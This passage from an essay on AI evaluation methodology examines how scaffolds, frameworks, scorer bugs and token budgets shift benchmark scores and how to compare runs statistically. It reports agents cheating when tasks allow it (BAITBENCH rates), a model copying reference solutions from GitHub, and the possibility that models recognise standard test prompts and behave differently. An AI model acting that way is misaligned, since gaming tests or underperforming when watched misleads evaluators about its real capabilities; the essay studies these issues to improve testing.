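- Publish the graded fraction, which is the share of attempts that reached the scorer. "Accuracy 0.30, graded 51%" would have made most readers stop before they drew any conclusion about general-purpose agents.
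- Add up costs from the outermost record of each model call, and print the ratio of the total with nested records to the total without them. A ratio of exactly 2 almost certainly means that the software counted every call twice.
- Label each recorded action with whoever produced it: the agent, the simulated customer or the scorer. Better still, run the scorer's copy of the solution in a separate environment.
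- Name the version of the scorer and of the tasks with every score. When grading old attempts again, publish the verdicts that changed, and stop with an error if too many replayed tool calls give a different result from the original.

The graded fraction seems the most useful for safety tests, because it requires only a count and targets an error that can hide a dangerous capability. It has to count only the attempts that the scorer examined. If it counted every attempt with a score, it would have been 100% for the Generalist, since HAL had given the ungraded attempts a 0.

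Running the scorer in a separate environment would do more than adding a label, because it would also have prevented Chen's error. Only the benchmark's maintainers can make that change, while a framework's developers can add the labels themselves. The τ²-bench leaderboard already implements part of the advice on versions. Since release 2.0.0, it has shown old and new results on separate tabs, with a warning not to compare them.

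These checks all look for errors Liu already knew about, so they could miss an unfamiliar one. They also don't help with copies of the data that people downloaded before the notices appeared. For those, Liu suggests including a machine-readable list of known errors in the archive itself, so that anyone who has the data also has the corrections.

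## GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 and the limits a common scaffold sets

Liu's checks are meant to find faulty software, but a scaffold that works as designed can still keep a model from performing as well as it can. On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI benchmarks, published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same problems. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% with one scaffold and 99.9% with another. Two testers who had both used the first scaffold would have agreed that the benchmark was still far from solved.

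ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based puzzle games on a two-dimensional grid. Players get no instructions, so they have to discover the rules and the goal by experimenting. People can solve every game, but the score also depends on how many actions a player needs compared with a human baseline. The average human tester therefore scored only about 48% on the public games, according to an estimate in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

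### What the scaffolds kept between turns

A language model doesn't retain earlier calls, so the scaffold has to send it the information it needs from previous turns. ARC Prize calls its two scaffolds the Standard harness and the Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface, and a model carries forward the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, it preserved the private reasoning from earlier turns and used compaction, which condenses a conversation that has grown too long.

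OpenAI had already studied these features in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It found that the benchmark's official scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and kept only its past moves and some brief notes, so Sol had to work out the game again on each turn. When the history passed 175,000 characters, the scaffold also dropped the oldest messages. With retained reasoning and compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens.

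OpenAI had an interest in this result, since it made the company's model look better and the post recommends its own programming interface. But ARC Prize's results for Astra show the same pattern at every level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model thinks before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) | 35.9 points |
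| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) | 39.1 points |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) | 45.1 points |
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) | 59.8 points |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) | 80.5 points |

The two headline scores are each scaffold's best result, and they come from different effort settings. When both scaffolds use the same setting, their scores differ by 36 to 81 points, depending on the setting. The scaffold also changes what a tester would conclude about reasoning effort. Going from low to max effort more than triples the score with the Standard harness but adds less than a point with the Provider Adapter harness, partly because the score there is already close to the highest possible at low effort.

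ARC Prize also lists runs with effort set to "none", in which Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* treats this as the strongest evidence that the scaffold mattered more than the reasoning. I would be careful with that evidence. According to UK AISI's notes for Inspect 0.3.267, Astra doesn't accept the "none" setting, so it isn't clear how much the model reasoned in those runs. The low-effort results support the same argument without this problem.

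### Comparing models and assessing risk

ARC Prize treats the lower score as the like-for-like one because every model gets the same interface, so differences between models can't come from their developers' memory software. It also believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under these conditions, since the interface provides all the information a player needs.

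The foundation originally barred custom scaffolds for a related reason, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. It wanted to measure the model's intelligence, not that of the people who built a system for the task. In tests with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known game with a hand-built scaffold and 0% on an unfamiliar game.

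This is a good reason to exclude a scaffold that contains a strategy for the games, but a weaker reason to exclude retained reasoning and compaction, which OpenAI uses in ChatGPT and Codex and which contain nothing about ARC-AGI-3. Using the same interface for every model can also handicap some more than others. OpenAI trains its models with access to their earlier reasoning, so removing that access may hurt them more than it hurts another company's model that was trained differently.

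However, comparing the two kinds of score can be badly misleading. After Astra's release, many reports compared its 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW acknowledges that its own launch coverage did this. With the Standard harness for both models, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a large improvement.

A risk assessor needs to know what people could do with the model, and people won't restrict themselves to a neutral interface. ChatGPT and Codex users get retained reasoning and compaction automatically, and programmers can turn them on. If ARC-AGI-3 measured a dangerous capability, an assessor who relied on the Standard score of 62.7% would underestimate the capability Astra's users already had. That score would still be useful for ranking models, but it wouldn't be an upper bound on what Astra can do.

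Even the Provider Adapter harness doesn't give the model everything a determined user could. ARC Prize also tested Astra in PRO-LONG, a scaffold that lets the model write and run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra built a route finder, then added programs to handle combat and moving patrols. ARC Prize says these results reflect the model and its tools together, which makes them less suitable for comparison with people who had no such tools. Risk assessment, however, is concerned with what the model and its tools can do together.

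ARC Prize now plans to publish both scores with clear labels. This seems the best solution, as long as people who quote the scores also quote the labels.

### Scaffold effects on other benchmarks

Scaffolds also have large effects outside puzzle games. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the scaffold often matters more than the model on long tasks, at least when the models are about equally capable. In one of its examples, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of SWE-bench Pro tasks with a standardized scaffold called SEAL and 55.4% with Claude Code. That 9.5-point difference is about twice the 4.9-point gap between the highest and lowest scores of six leading models tested with SEAL.

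These figures need some caution because they come from a leaderboard run by Morph, whose search tool appears in the same comparison, and because many of the benchmark's tasks were later found to be defective. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) repaired or removed 480 of the original 731. It also reports that an unnamed frontier model had copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks it had apparently solved, and that only 237 of those successes remained when GitHub was blocked. If SEAL and Claude Code gave Opus 4.5 different access to the web, copying could explain part of the 9.5-point gap.

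Zhang and colleagues also cite much larger gaps that HAL measured on a small version of SWE-bench Verified. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% with a specialised scaffold and 34% with HAL's Generalist, and the gap for o4-mini was nearly 48 points. HAL had left many of the Generalist's attempts at airline tasks ungraded. The coding tasks may not have the same fault, but I would want to see what fraction of those attempts were graded before attributing the whole gap to the scaffold.

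Scaffolds can also change which model comes out ahead. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, measured this with a statistic they call inter-scaffold reliability. It is like the measures that researchers use to check whether two human graders agree, with scaffolds in place of the graders. In simplified notation, the formula is:

reliability = (M + T/n) / (M + T/n + S + R/n)

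M is the variation due to lasting differences between models, T to models being better at particular tasks, and S to models working better with particular scaffolds. R is the remaining variation, and n is the number of tasks. T/n counts towards agreement because both scaffolds run the same tasks. When n is very large, the reliability is 0.5 if M equals S. If S is zero, it is close to 1, and any two scaffolds should rank the models in nearly the same order.

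Across nine benchmarks from HAL, the estimates ranged from 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web, a test of web navigation, to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard. On a test with very many tasks, 0.151 would mean that S was more than five times M. The estimates are rough because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds. Hardy and colleagues calculate that even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of the model rankings by less than 0.1.

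The formula has no term for a scaffold's average effect. If one scaffold lowered every model's score by 30 points, the models would stay in the same order and the reliability wouldn't change. This is fine for a leaderboard, but agreement between rankings is not evidence that testers haven't underestimated a dangerous capability.

A scaffold can also handle so much of a task that the choice of model hardly affects the score. ComtradeBench tests whether agents can collect trade records from an unreliable data service. Its developers audited it in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026). The benchmark's usual scaffold retried failed requests, fetched every page, removed duplicates and submitted the result, so seven models sent identical output. On the published leaderboard, Claude and Kimi both scored 97.5, while a script with no language model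 scored 96.8.

The scorer also gave invented records the same score as correct ones if the accompanying report looked right. When the developers made the models do the work themselves and checked their records against the correct ones, scores ranged from 0.974 for Claude Fable 5 to 0 for two smaller models. Correcting only the scorer would have left the models tied. ComtradeBench is a fairly artificial test, but it shows that a shared scaffold can inflate scores as well as limit them.

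### Evidence that the scaffold often matters little

Many comparisons of scaffolds run each combination of model and scaffold only once, although a model can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) therefore compared the effect of changing the scaffold with the effect of running the same one again. They tested seven models on SWE-bench Verified with Claude Code, the open-source coding agent OpenCode, and mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model little more than a command line.

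On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the scaffold reversed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, the same percentage as repeating a run with nothing changed. Changing the model reversed 26%. On a larger set of about 445 tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 points across four models. The data make an average difference of more than about 1 point unlikely.

Single runs were misleading even on the larger set. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the three scaffolds scored within 0.2 points of each other in one run. In the next, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode. The difference was statistically significant in that run but not when the two runs were combined.

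There were exceptions. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the others. It ended an attempt when a response reached the maximum length, which happened 34 times, and 33 of those attempts failed. Claude Code also cut off responses at its limit, but it then prompted the model to continue. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hardest tasks, however, OpenCode scored 14 points above mini-SWE-agent. *SciWorkBench* (2026), a benchmark of scientific work, similarly found that whether Claude Code or Codex gave the better score depended on the model. So a tester can't find the best scaffold once and use it for every model and task.

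Dan and colleagues also tested three open-weight models on their repaired version of SWE-bench Pro. Differences between tasks explained 32% of the variation in results, differences between models 2.7%, and differences between scaffolds 0.3%. This weakens the argument that the scaffold usually matters more than the model, especially since the 45.9% and 55.4% came from the unrepaired version.

METR has tested whether its own simple scaffolds hold models back. In *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), it compared Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct and Claude Code, and GPT-5 in Triframe and Codex. Triframe is a METR scaffold, more elaborate than ReAct, in which copies of the model propose several possible actions and other copies choose the best one. When METR resampled the results many times, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither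 difference was significant.

METR suggests that the companies' agents have less of an advantage here because they are designed for people who check on the work and reply. It also warns that its adaptations of these agents were still rough, and that a version of GPT-5 specialised for Codex might have done better. Trying the new scaffolds didn't improve the scores, but it did expose a fault in the scoring. When the new scaffolds did much worse on a task, METR read the transcripts and found that the scoring code had rejected some correct answers because of extra spaces or line breaks.

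These results are compatible with the large effect on ARC-AGI-3. Liu and Han compared scaffolds that people use for coding, and METR compared general scaffolds with commercial coding agents, whereas the Standard harness left out something that OpenAI's models had learned to rely on. The tasks probably matter too. An agent that forgets its earlier thoughts about a program can reread the files, but what it has worked out about an unfamiliar game may exist only in its reasoning. SWE-bench Verified could also understate the effect of scaffolds, because a model that has memorised a solution needs less help to produce it.

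### Limits in Inspect's code and in its default settings

METR ran all these scaffolds on Inspect. If Inspect itself had limited the models, it could have limited them in every scaffold, and the comparison wouldn't have revealed it. UK AISI's notes on recent versions describe several problems of this kind:

- Until version 0.3.261 (30 August 2026), Inspect shortened long submitted answers to the maximum size it allowed for a tool's output. Part of a correct answer might never have reached the scorer. It also shortened reports from subagents, the helpers that a main agent can start, and did so twice.
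- Until version 0.3.262 (2 September), an outside scaffold that used Google's format to request a particular thinking budget could silently get the model's default instead.
- Until version 0.3.278 (9 October), several standard functions for building prompts moved text after images, even if the task's author had put the text first. UK AISI warns that baselines may shift when testers rerun such tasks.
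- The same version corrected a mistake in counting the length of conversations with OpenAI's reasoning models. Inspect had counted earlier reasoning twice, so it started compaction too early.
- Until version 0.3.281 (15 October), Grok models and Meta's Muse models lost their reasoning between turns if testers reached them through litellm-proxy, one of several ways to connect Inspect to a model. That connection had existed for only about three weeks.
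- Until version 0.3.287 (31 October), some long responses from Gemini stopped at a limit on the output of a single request.

The notes don't give the size of any of these effects. The problem with Grok and Muse resembles the one GPT-5.6 Sol had on ARC-AGI-3, where lost reasoning accounted for part of a threefold difference. On a short task, though, the Grok and Muse problem might have made no difference. None of these problems stopped a run, so testers had little reason to notice them. By contrast, requests to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models through Amazon's Bedrock service failed every time until version 0.3.269, so nobody could have mistaken that problem for a lack of ability.

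Most of these limits were built into Inspect's code, so testers could avoid them only by editing the code or connecting to the model in another way. Other limits are default settings, such as the maximum size of a tool's output, which determines how much of a long file the agent sees when it prints the file. Testers can change this setting, and since version 0.3.261 a tool's developer can give the tool its own limit or none. But two testers who both keep the default will hide the same part of the file from the model.

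Testers can find a problem caused by a default setting more easily than one caused by a limit in the code. If they suspect a default, they can change it and rerun some of the tasks in Inspect. Changing the settings may have no effect on a limit in the code, so they would have to compare what the scaffold sent with what the model received, or run the model outside Inspect.

Updates can also introduce limits. Until version 0.3.277 (6 October), Inspect's maximum output size didn't apply to certain tools that it provides to outside scaffolds. UK AISI regarded this as a bug and extended the limit to those tools. This makes Inspect more consistent, but an agent that had depended on long outputs from those tools could now score lower solely because of the update.

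ARC Prize's Standard harness deliberately discards information so that models face the same conditions, and anyone who wants a comparable score has to accept that restriction. I think this kind of limit is the hardest for a group of testers to give up, because they could no longer compare new results with old ones.

### Token budgets

Every tester has to choose how many tokens a model may use, and a low limit can make the model look less capable than it is, as it did in the UK institute's cybersecurity tests. If the institute and a developer had both stopped at 2.5 million tokens, they would have agreed on an estimate that was far too low.

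More tokens don't always help. In METR's comparison, Opus 4.5 originally had a budget of 8 million tokens. METR plotted the model's time horizon at successive points in the budget, counting any unfinished attempt as a failure. With Claude Code, the curve hadn't clearly levelled off by 8 million, which suggested the agent might need more. METR repeated the measurement with 32 million tokens, and the preliminary result barely changed. This doesn't conflict with the UK institute's result, because the institute increased its budget 20-fold rather than fourfold, and the models and tasks were different.

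Both findings suggest that testers should vary the budget and check how the results change, instead of adopting the one everyone else uses. In tests of dangerous capabilities, this seems especially worthwhile for tasks the model failed after running out of tokens.

The amount of work a model can do within the same token budget also depends on the scaffold. Liu and Han found that Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step, while mini-SWE-agent sends about 800. If a tester counts every token the model reads, those instructions alone would use up a budget of 2.5 million tokens after about 150 steps in Claude Code and more than 3,000 in mini-SWE-agent. The conversation itself uses many more tokens, though, and a simpler scaffold may need more steps. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent took 141 steps, compared with 104 for Claude Code, and used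 the most tokens of the three scaffolds.

Scaffolds can also waste tokens through plain mistakes. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) compared five scaffolds using the same model, Kimi K3. Several started SWE-bench Verified tasks in the wrong Python environment, so the model repeatedly hit errors when it tried to load software it needed. Such a mistake mainly costs money when the budget is generous, but it could turn a success into a failure when the budget is tight.

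### Whether models recognise the standard prompts

Testers who keep a shared scaffold's default prompt send every model the same opening instructions. If a model had learned to recognise those instructions, it might behave better in tests than elsewhere, or do less than it could. All of those testers would then see the same unrepresentative behaviour. Separate scaffolds would give the model fewer fixed phrases to recognise, although it might still recognise a test from the tasks themselves.

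On the other hand, METR noticed that GPT-5 often ended its runs in Codex by offering further help, such as saving its changes to the project, to a user who didn't exist. METR took this as a sign that the model didn't realise it was in an automated test. But this was an impression from reading transcripts, and it concerned OpenAI's own scaffold rather than the standard prompts of a shared framework.

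*BAITBENCH* (2026) comes closer, because it measures whether agents cheat when a task allows it. GPT-5.4 cheated in 50.9% of runs in its developer's scaffold and 58.0% in OpenCode, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 cheated in 71.1% of runs in its developer's scaffold and 67.0% in OpenCode. Neither difference was statistically significant. This is mild evidence that a familiar scaffold doesn't have a large effect, but the comparison changed the prompt, the tools and the rest of the scaffold together, so it doesn't measure recognition either.

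A direct test would keep the model, tools and tasks the same and change only the prompt's wording. Half the runs would use Inspect's default prompt, and the other half would use a new prompt with the same meaning. Testers could then compare the scores, the rate of cheating, and how often the model mentions being tested. They would need to repeat the runs with each prompt, since Liu and Han's results show how much outcomes can vary between identical runs.

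## The same tasks run in two frameworks

A tester can measure a framework's effect on scores by running the same model on the same tasks in a second framework. A large difference means at least one framework is doing something its users may not expect. A small difference is harder to interpret, because the frameworks may share a fault or the test may have too few tasks and runs to detect their effect.

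### Three implementations of MMLU

In 2023, people noticed that Meta's LLaMA models had much lower MMLU scores on the Open LLM Leaderboard than in Meta's own paper. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The leaderboard belonged to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and it used the LM Evaluation Harness, an open-source framework from the nonprofit lab EleutherAI. Meta had instead adapted the code of the Berkeley researchers who created MMLU.

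Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compared eight models in both implementations and in HELM, a framework from Stanford University. The table shows the results for four of the models.

| Model | Berkeley code | HELM | EleutherAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |

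MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so chance would normally move a score by less than a point. It can't explain LLaMA-65B's 15-point gap.

The prompts differed slightly. Berkeley's began with a line introducing multiple-choice questions on a named subject, such as US foreign policy. HELM kept this line and added "Question:" before each question. EleutherAI's framework left the line out and added "Question:" before each question and "Choices:" before the options.

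The implementations also had different ways of reading the answer. A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and each implementation used these probabilities differently:

- Berkeley's code compared the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D and took the highest.
- HELM took the most probable token of all, which had to be the right letter.
- EleutherAI's framework compared the probabilities of the four complete answers, each consisting of the letter and the text after it.

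In an example from Hugging Face, the right letter is the most probable of the four, but the model's most probable next word is "Zygote". Berkeley's code would give the model a point and HELM wouldn't. EleutherAI's framework combined the probabilities of every token in an answer, so its result would depend on the wording of all four answers, and a long answer could lose to a short one unless the framework corrected for length.

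Hugging Face didn't change the prompt and the reading method separately, so we can't tell how much each affected the scores. But the Berkeley and HELM scores were within 2.4 points of each other for all eight models, even though HELM's rule was stricter. All three implementations showed the model five solved questions first, which probably led most models to answer with a letter. The large gap therefore more likely comes from EleutherAI's scoring of complete answers or its larger changes to the prompt.

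A bug may also explain part of the difference in scores. In *Issue with LLAMA MMLU results*, a discussion on the leaderboard's Hugging Face site, a user blamed a fault in how EleutherAI's framework split text into tokens. The user claimed that a later version would raise the scores of LLaMA-based models by about 5 points on average and bring LLaMA-65B's score to 63.7%.

The effect differed between models, so adding a fixed number of points to every score would not have corrected the leaderboard. EleutherAI's framework lowered the scores of the strongest models and raised those of the weakest, including GPT-NeoX-20B, which did little better than guessing in the other implementations. It also put Falcon-40B 4 points ahead of LLaMA-65B, whereas the other implementations put it 7 or 8 points behind.

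Hugging Face was unsure which method was best. It considered choosing the one with the highest average score, to show as much of the models' ability as possible, but noted that comparing only four letters gives weaker models a hint. Volunteers eventually changed EleutherAI's framework to resemble Berkeley's code and match its numbers. This made the leaderboard comparable with Meta's paper, but because one implementation had been adjusted to match the other, later agreement between them was weaker evidence that either was right.

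### Telling a real difference from chance

Tests of AI agents usually have far fewer tasks than MMLU, so chance matters more. In an invented example, an agent passes 50 of 100 tasks in framework A and 56 in framework B, with one attempt at each task. If we treat these as two unrelated samples, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.50 × 0.50 / 100 + 0.56 × 0.44 / 100) ≈ 0.07

or 7 percentage points, which is more than the 6-point gap. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 8 points in A's favor to 20 points in B's. Two identical frameworks would produce a gap of at least this size roughly four times in ten.

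This calculation ignores the fact that the tasks were the same. A tester who compares the results task by task can learn more from the same data. Here are two patterns that would both give scores of 50% and 56%:

| Result | Pattern 1 | Pattern 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pass in both frameworks | 38 tasks | 50 tasks |
| Pass only in A | 12 tasks | 0 tasks |
| Pass only in B | 18 tasks | 6 tasks |
| Fail in both frameworks | 32 tasks | 44 tasks |

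Only the tasks with different results can show which framework gives higher scores. In pattern 1, 30 of these tasks split 18 to 12. Thirty coin tosses split at least that unevenly about 36% of the time. In pattern 2, B gives the higher score on all six, and six coin tosses all land the same way only about 3% of the time. So pattern 2 gives some reason to suspect a real difference, while pattern 1 gives almost none.

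Repeating the runs is the best way to tell whether a gap between the two frameworks is real. When Liu and Han reran agents on hard coding tasks without changing anything, a median of 13% of the outcomes reversed. At that rate, two runs of 100 tasks in the same framework would disagree on about 13 tasks, and the standard error of the difference would be about 3.6 points (√13). Running every task r times in each framework and averaging the results would reduce the standard error to 3.6/√r, or about 1.3 points with eight runs. A gap that was still 6 points after eight runs would almost certainly be real, while one that had shrunk to 1 point could easily be luck.

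With the same amount of noise, a tester would need about 26 runs of every task in each framework to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2 points. With three runs, the true difference would have to be about 6 points for the same chance of detection.

Repeated runs also show where to look for a fault. If an agent passes a task eight times out of eight in one framework and never in the other, somebody should read the transcripts, even if the overall scores are close.

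### METR's move from Vivaria to Inspect

METR made two changes at once before estimating the new time horizons in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). It moved from Vivaria, the framework it had built in 2023, to Inspect, and it expanded its task suite from 170 tasks to 228 by adding 73 and removing 15. It also revised 53 of the tasks it kept.

To separate the effects of the two changes, METR ran five models on the old tasks in both frameworks. It also ran three of those models on the new suite in both frameworks. The table gives each model's 50% time horizon in minutes. A dash means METR published no estimate.

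| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | – | 320 |

On the old tasks, moving to Inspect lowered the estimate for three models and raised it for two. METR also used a paired t-test to compare each model's success rates task by task in the two frameworks. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria, while the other three models showed no significant difference.

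METR's published confidence intervals would not have shown this. GPT-4o's ran from 4.2 to 18.1 minutes in Vivaria and from 2.8 to 12.4 in Inspect, so they overlap heavily. They are wide mainly because they account for how results might vary with a different choice of tasks. That uncertainty is irrelevant when both frameworks run the same tasks, so the intervals can overlap even when the difference is real.

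Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was 34% longer in Inspect, but its success rates didn't differ significantly between the two frameworks. METR estimates a time horizon from a model's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths. A forum post, *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, points out that the uncertainty in this estimate depends mostly on tasks of the length that a model passes about half the time. The old suite had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more, so a few results could move a strong model's estimate a lot. METR repeats its runs to reduce this noise, about eight times per model according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, but repeats can't make up for a shortage of long tasks.

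METR thinks GPT-4o and o3 were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold, including its prompts, and that Vivaria's scaffold "for some reason" got slightly better performance from them. This is plausible, but it means the scaffold changed along with the framework. METR would have had to run the same scaffold in both frameworks to isolate Inspect's effect. If METR is right about the cause, a tester might recover the lost performance on Inspect by changing the scaffold.

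METR also looked for individual tasks on which the frameworks disagreed. Models averaged higher in Vivaria on 51 tasks and in Inspect on 31, but the difference was significant on only three tasks, which could easily happen by chance among so many. METR examined the outliers and found nothing systematic. But this check compared only five models on each task, so it could have missed a fault that affected one or two tasks, or only one model.

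METR concludes that the framework accounts for a relatively small share of the changes in its estimates, and that most came from the new tasks and random noise. The results for o3 support this, since switching from Vivaria to Inspect lowered o3's time horizon by 16 minutes on the old tasks and raised it by 3 minutes on the new ones. Changing the tasks raised it by 22 minutes in Vivaria and 41 minutes in Inspect.

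GPT-4o is a less clear case. Its estimate was about 6 minutes after a change to either the framework or the tasks alone, and 5 after both. Whichever change we suppose METR made first explains most of the decline.

For most models, METR didn't publish enough to separate the effects of the two changes. GPT-5's estimate rose by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214, but there is no figure for GPT-5 with only one of the changes. One early version of GPT-4 is easier to interpret, because METR tested it on the new tasks in Vivaria before OpenAI withdrew the model. Its estimate fell by 35%, which Inspect can't have caused.

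METR removed or revised old tasks mainly because their descriptions were confusing, they were easy to cheat on, or their scoring code had errors. These faults had affected both frameworks. The two also shared METR's statistical analysis, so an error there would distort the estimates from either one. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions that METR published a correction to a modelling error.

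### How Harbor compares a port with its original

METR compared frameworks once, when it was replacing one, while the developers of Harbor compare them for every benchmark they add. Harbor is an open-source framework that began as software for Terminal-Bench, the test of command-line work. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes how contributors ported more than 80 benchmarks to it.

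Without the ports to Harbor, connecting 80 benchmarks to the 22 agents it supports would take up to 1,760 pieces of software, one for each pair. With the ports, it takes 102, one for each benchmark and one for each agent.

A contributor has to show that a port gives the same results as the original. The procedure is roughly as follows:

1. The contributor converts each task into an instruction, an environment, a set of tests and a reference solution.
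2. Harbor runs the reference solutions, which should all pass. The contributor has to explain any that fail. This is called an oracle check, and it does the same job as the gold solver in Inspect Evals.
3. The contributor finds an agent that can run on both sides. If the original benchmark has no agent, the contributor adds one to a copy of its code. If it has its own special agent, the contributor tries to port that to Harbor.
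4. The contributor gives both sides the same model, tools, prompt and settings.
5. Each side runs the tasks several times, normally three, and the contributor compares the average scores.
6. If the averages differ by more than their standard errors can explain, the contributor looks for the cause and runs the comparison again.

An automated reviewer, up to three people and the team lead then check the port.

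The standard error of each average is s/√k, where k is the number of runs and s is the standard deviation of their scores. Suppose the original scores 50%, 52% and 54% in three runs, and the port scores 54%, 55% and 59%. The averages are 52% and 56%, with standard errors of about 1.2 and 1.5 points. The standard error of the difference is about 1.9 points, so the 4-point gap is just over two standard errors. That would be significant in a large sample, but three runs are too few to estimate the standard deviation well, and the gap is not significant under a t-test that allows for this.

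Shi and colleagues require the averages to agree "within a margin consistent with their standard errors", which doesn't set a fixed limit on the difference. A faulty port therefore passes more easily when the results are noisier. A stricter rule would set a tolerance in advance, such as 3 points, and accept a port only if the whole confidence interval lies within it. This would often require more than three runs, which is expensive for long agent tasks. Still, Harbor's method measures how much scores vary between runs, which the 5% rule in Inspect Evals doesn't.

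Some of the comparisons rest on much less evidence than others. The full CyberGym benchmark has 1,507 tasks in which an agent has to trigger a known vulnerability in real software. The parity test and the oracle check each used 10 of them, because the files for the full set take up about 10 terabytes. If 5% of the ported tasks were broken, a random sample of 10 would miss them all about 60% of the time.

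For several benchmarks, Harbor also relied on an indirect comparison. Someone had compared the original with an earlier port for Terminal-Bench, and the contributor compared that port with Harbor's. If each comparison allows an error of 3 points, Harbor's port could differ from the original by 6. For Aider Polyglot, a test of code editing, the second comparison had only one run, so it can't show how much the score varies between runs. Other ports had not completed a parity test when Shi and colleagues published their paper.

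### Faults that the checks found and missed

Porting exposed many faults in the original benchmarks, most of which made correct solutions fail:

- SWE-bench Pro's grader silently rejected reference solutions that did not end with a new line. Another 15 of its 731 reference solutions were invalid, and 9 ran out of time.
- SWT-Bench, which asks agents to write tests that reproduce a bug, failed nine reference solutions because its code misread the list of tests to check.
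- DA-Code, a data-science benchmark, needed 11 corrections to its scoring script before its own reference answers passed.
- GSO, which measures whether an agent can make code faster, failed 13 of 102 reference solutions because its timings varied between runs.

The oracle check can find faults like these without a second framework. Anyone who uses a benchmark can run its reference solutions, and a failure usually points to a specific task. A parity test is better at finding differences in prompts, tools or settings, which a reference solution never uses. But a parity test could miss all four faults above if the port copied the original scoring code.

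Some serious faults got past both checks. GAIA2 tests agents in simulated apps, where events such as incoming messages occur during the task. All 800 reference solutions passed, and the port completed a parity test on 100 tasks. People later reviewed four GAIA2 tasks and found that the port never triggered the events the scorer was waiting for. In one attempt, Claude Code worked for 36 hours and 270 steps and received only empty notifications.

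This may be because the port has two modes. The reference solutions and the parity test used the benchmark's own software and default agent, while agents such as Claude Code connect in another way. If only the second connection was broken, the parity test was accurate but covered a connection that most of Harbor's users wouldn't use.

The port of MMAU, a test of understanding speech, music and other sounds, gave the agent a written transcript instead of the audio. This might make a question about a speaker's emotion impossible to answer. The reference solutions still passed because they already contained the answers. The parity test covered all 1,000 tasks, but Harbor's rules allow contributors to change the input if they change it in both versions. If the original was also run on transcripts, the scores could have matched perfectly even though neither version tested hearing.

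The oracle check also can't find a wrong reference answer, because it submits the reference answer itself. In AA-LCR, a test of reasoning about long documents, the contributors corrected two wrong reference answers and removed another. Reviewers later found several more because all 16 combinations of model and scaffold had given the same answer, which differed from the reference answer.

Shi and colleagues found these faults while choosing tasks for a new benchmark of difficult problems. They began with 6,627 tasks and kept those that leading models passed in at most a third of 18 attempts. An AI model filtered these, and people then rejected about a third of the remaining tasks as broken. This process was good at finding tasks that no agent could pass, but poor at finding faults in a port that let agents pass without doing the work. Such a fault would have made the task look easy, so the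 first filter would have removed it before anyone read a transcript.

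## National safety institutes testing the same model together

In late 2024, three governments' AI safety institutes gave the same model the same school maths problems, and their scores differed by up to 6.5 percentage points. The institutes belonged to a new international network, which has since published two larger joint exercises in which members agreed on more of the setup beforehand. This made the results easier to compare but removed some of the differences that had exposed faults in the first exercise.

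The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator. The British government announced the change in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

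### Three scores on one maths test

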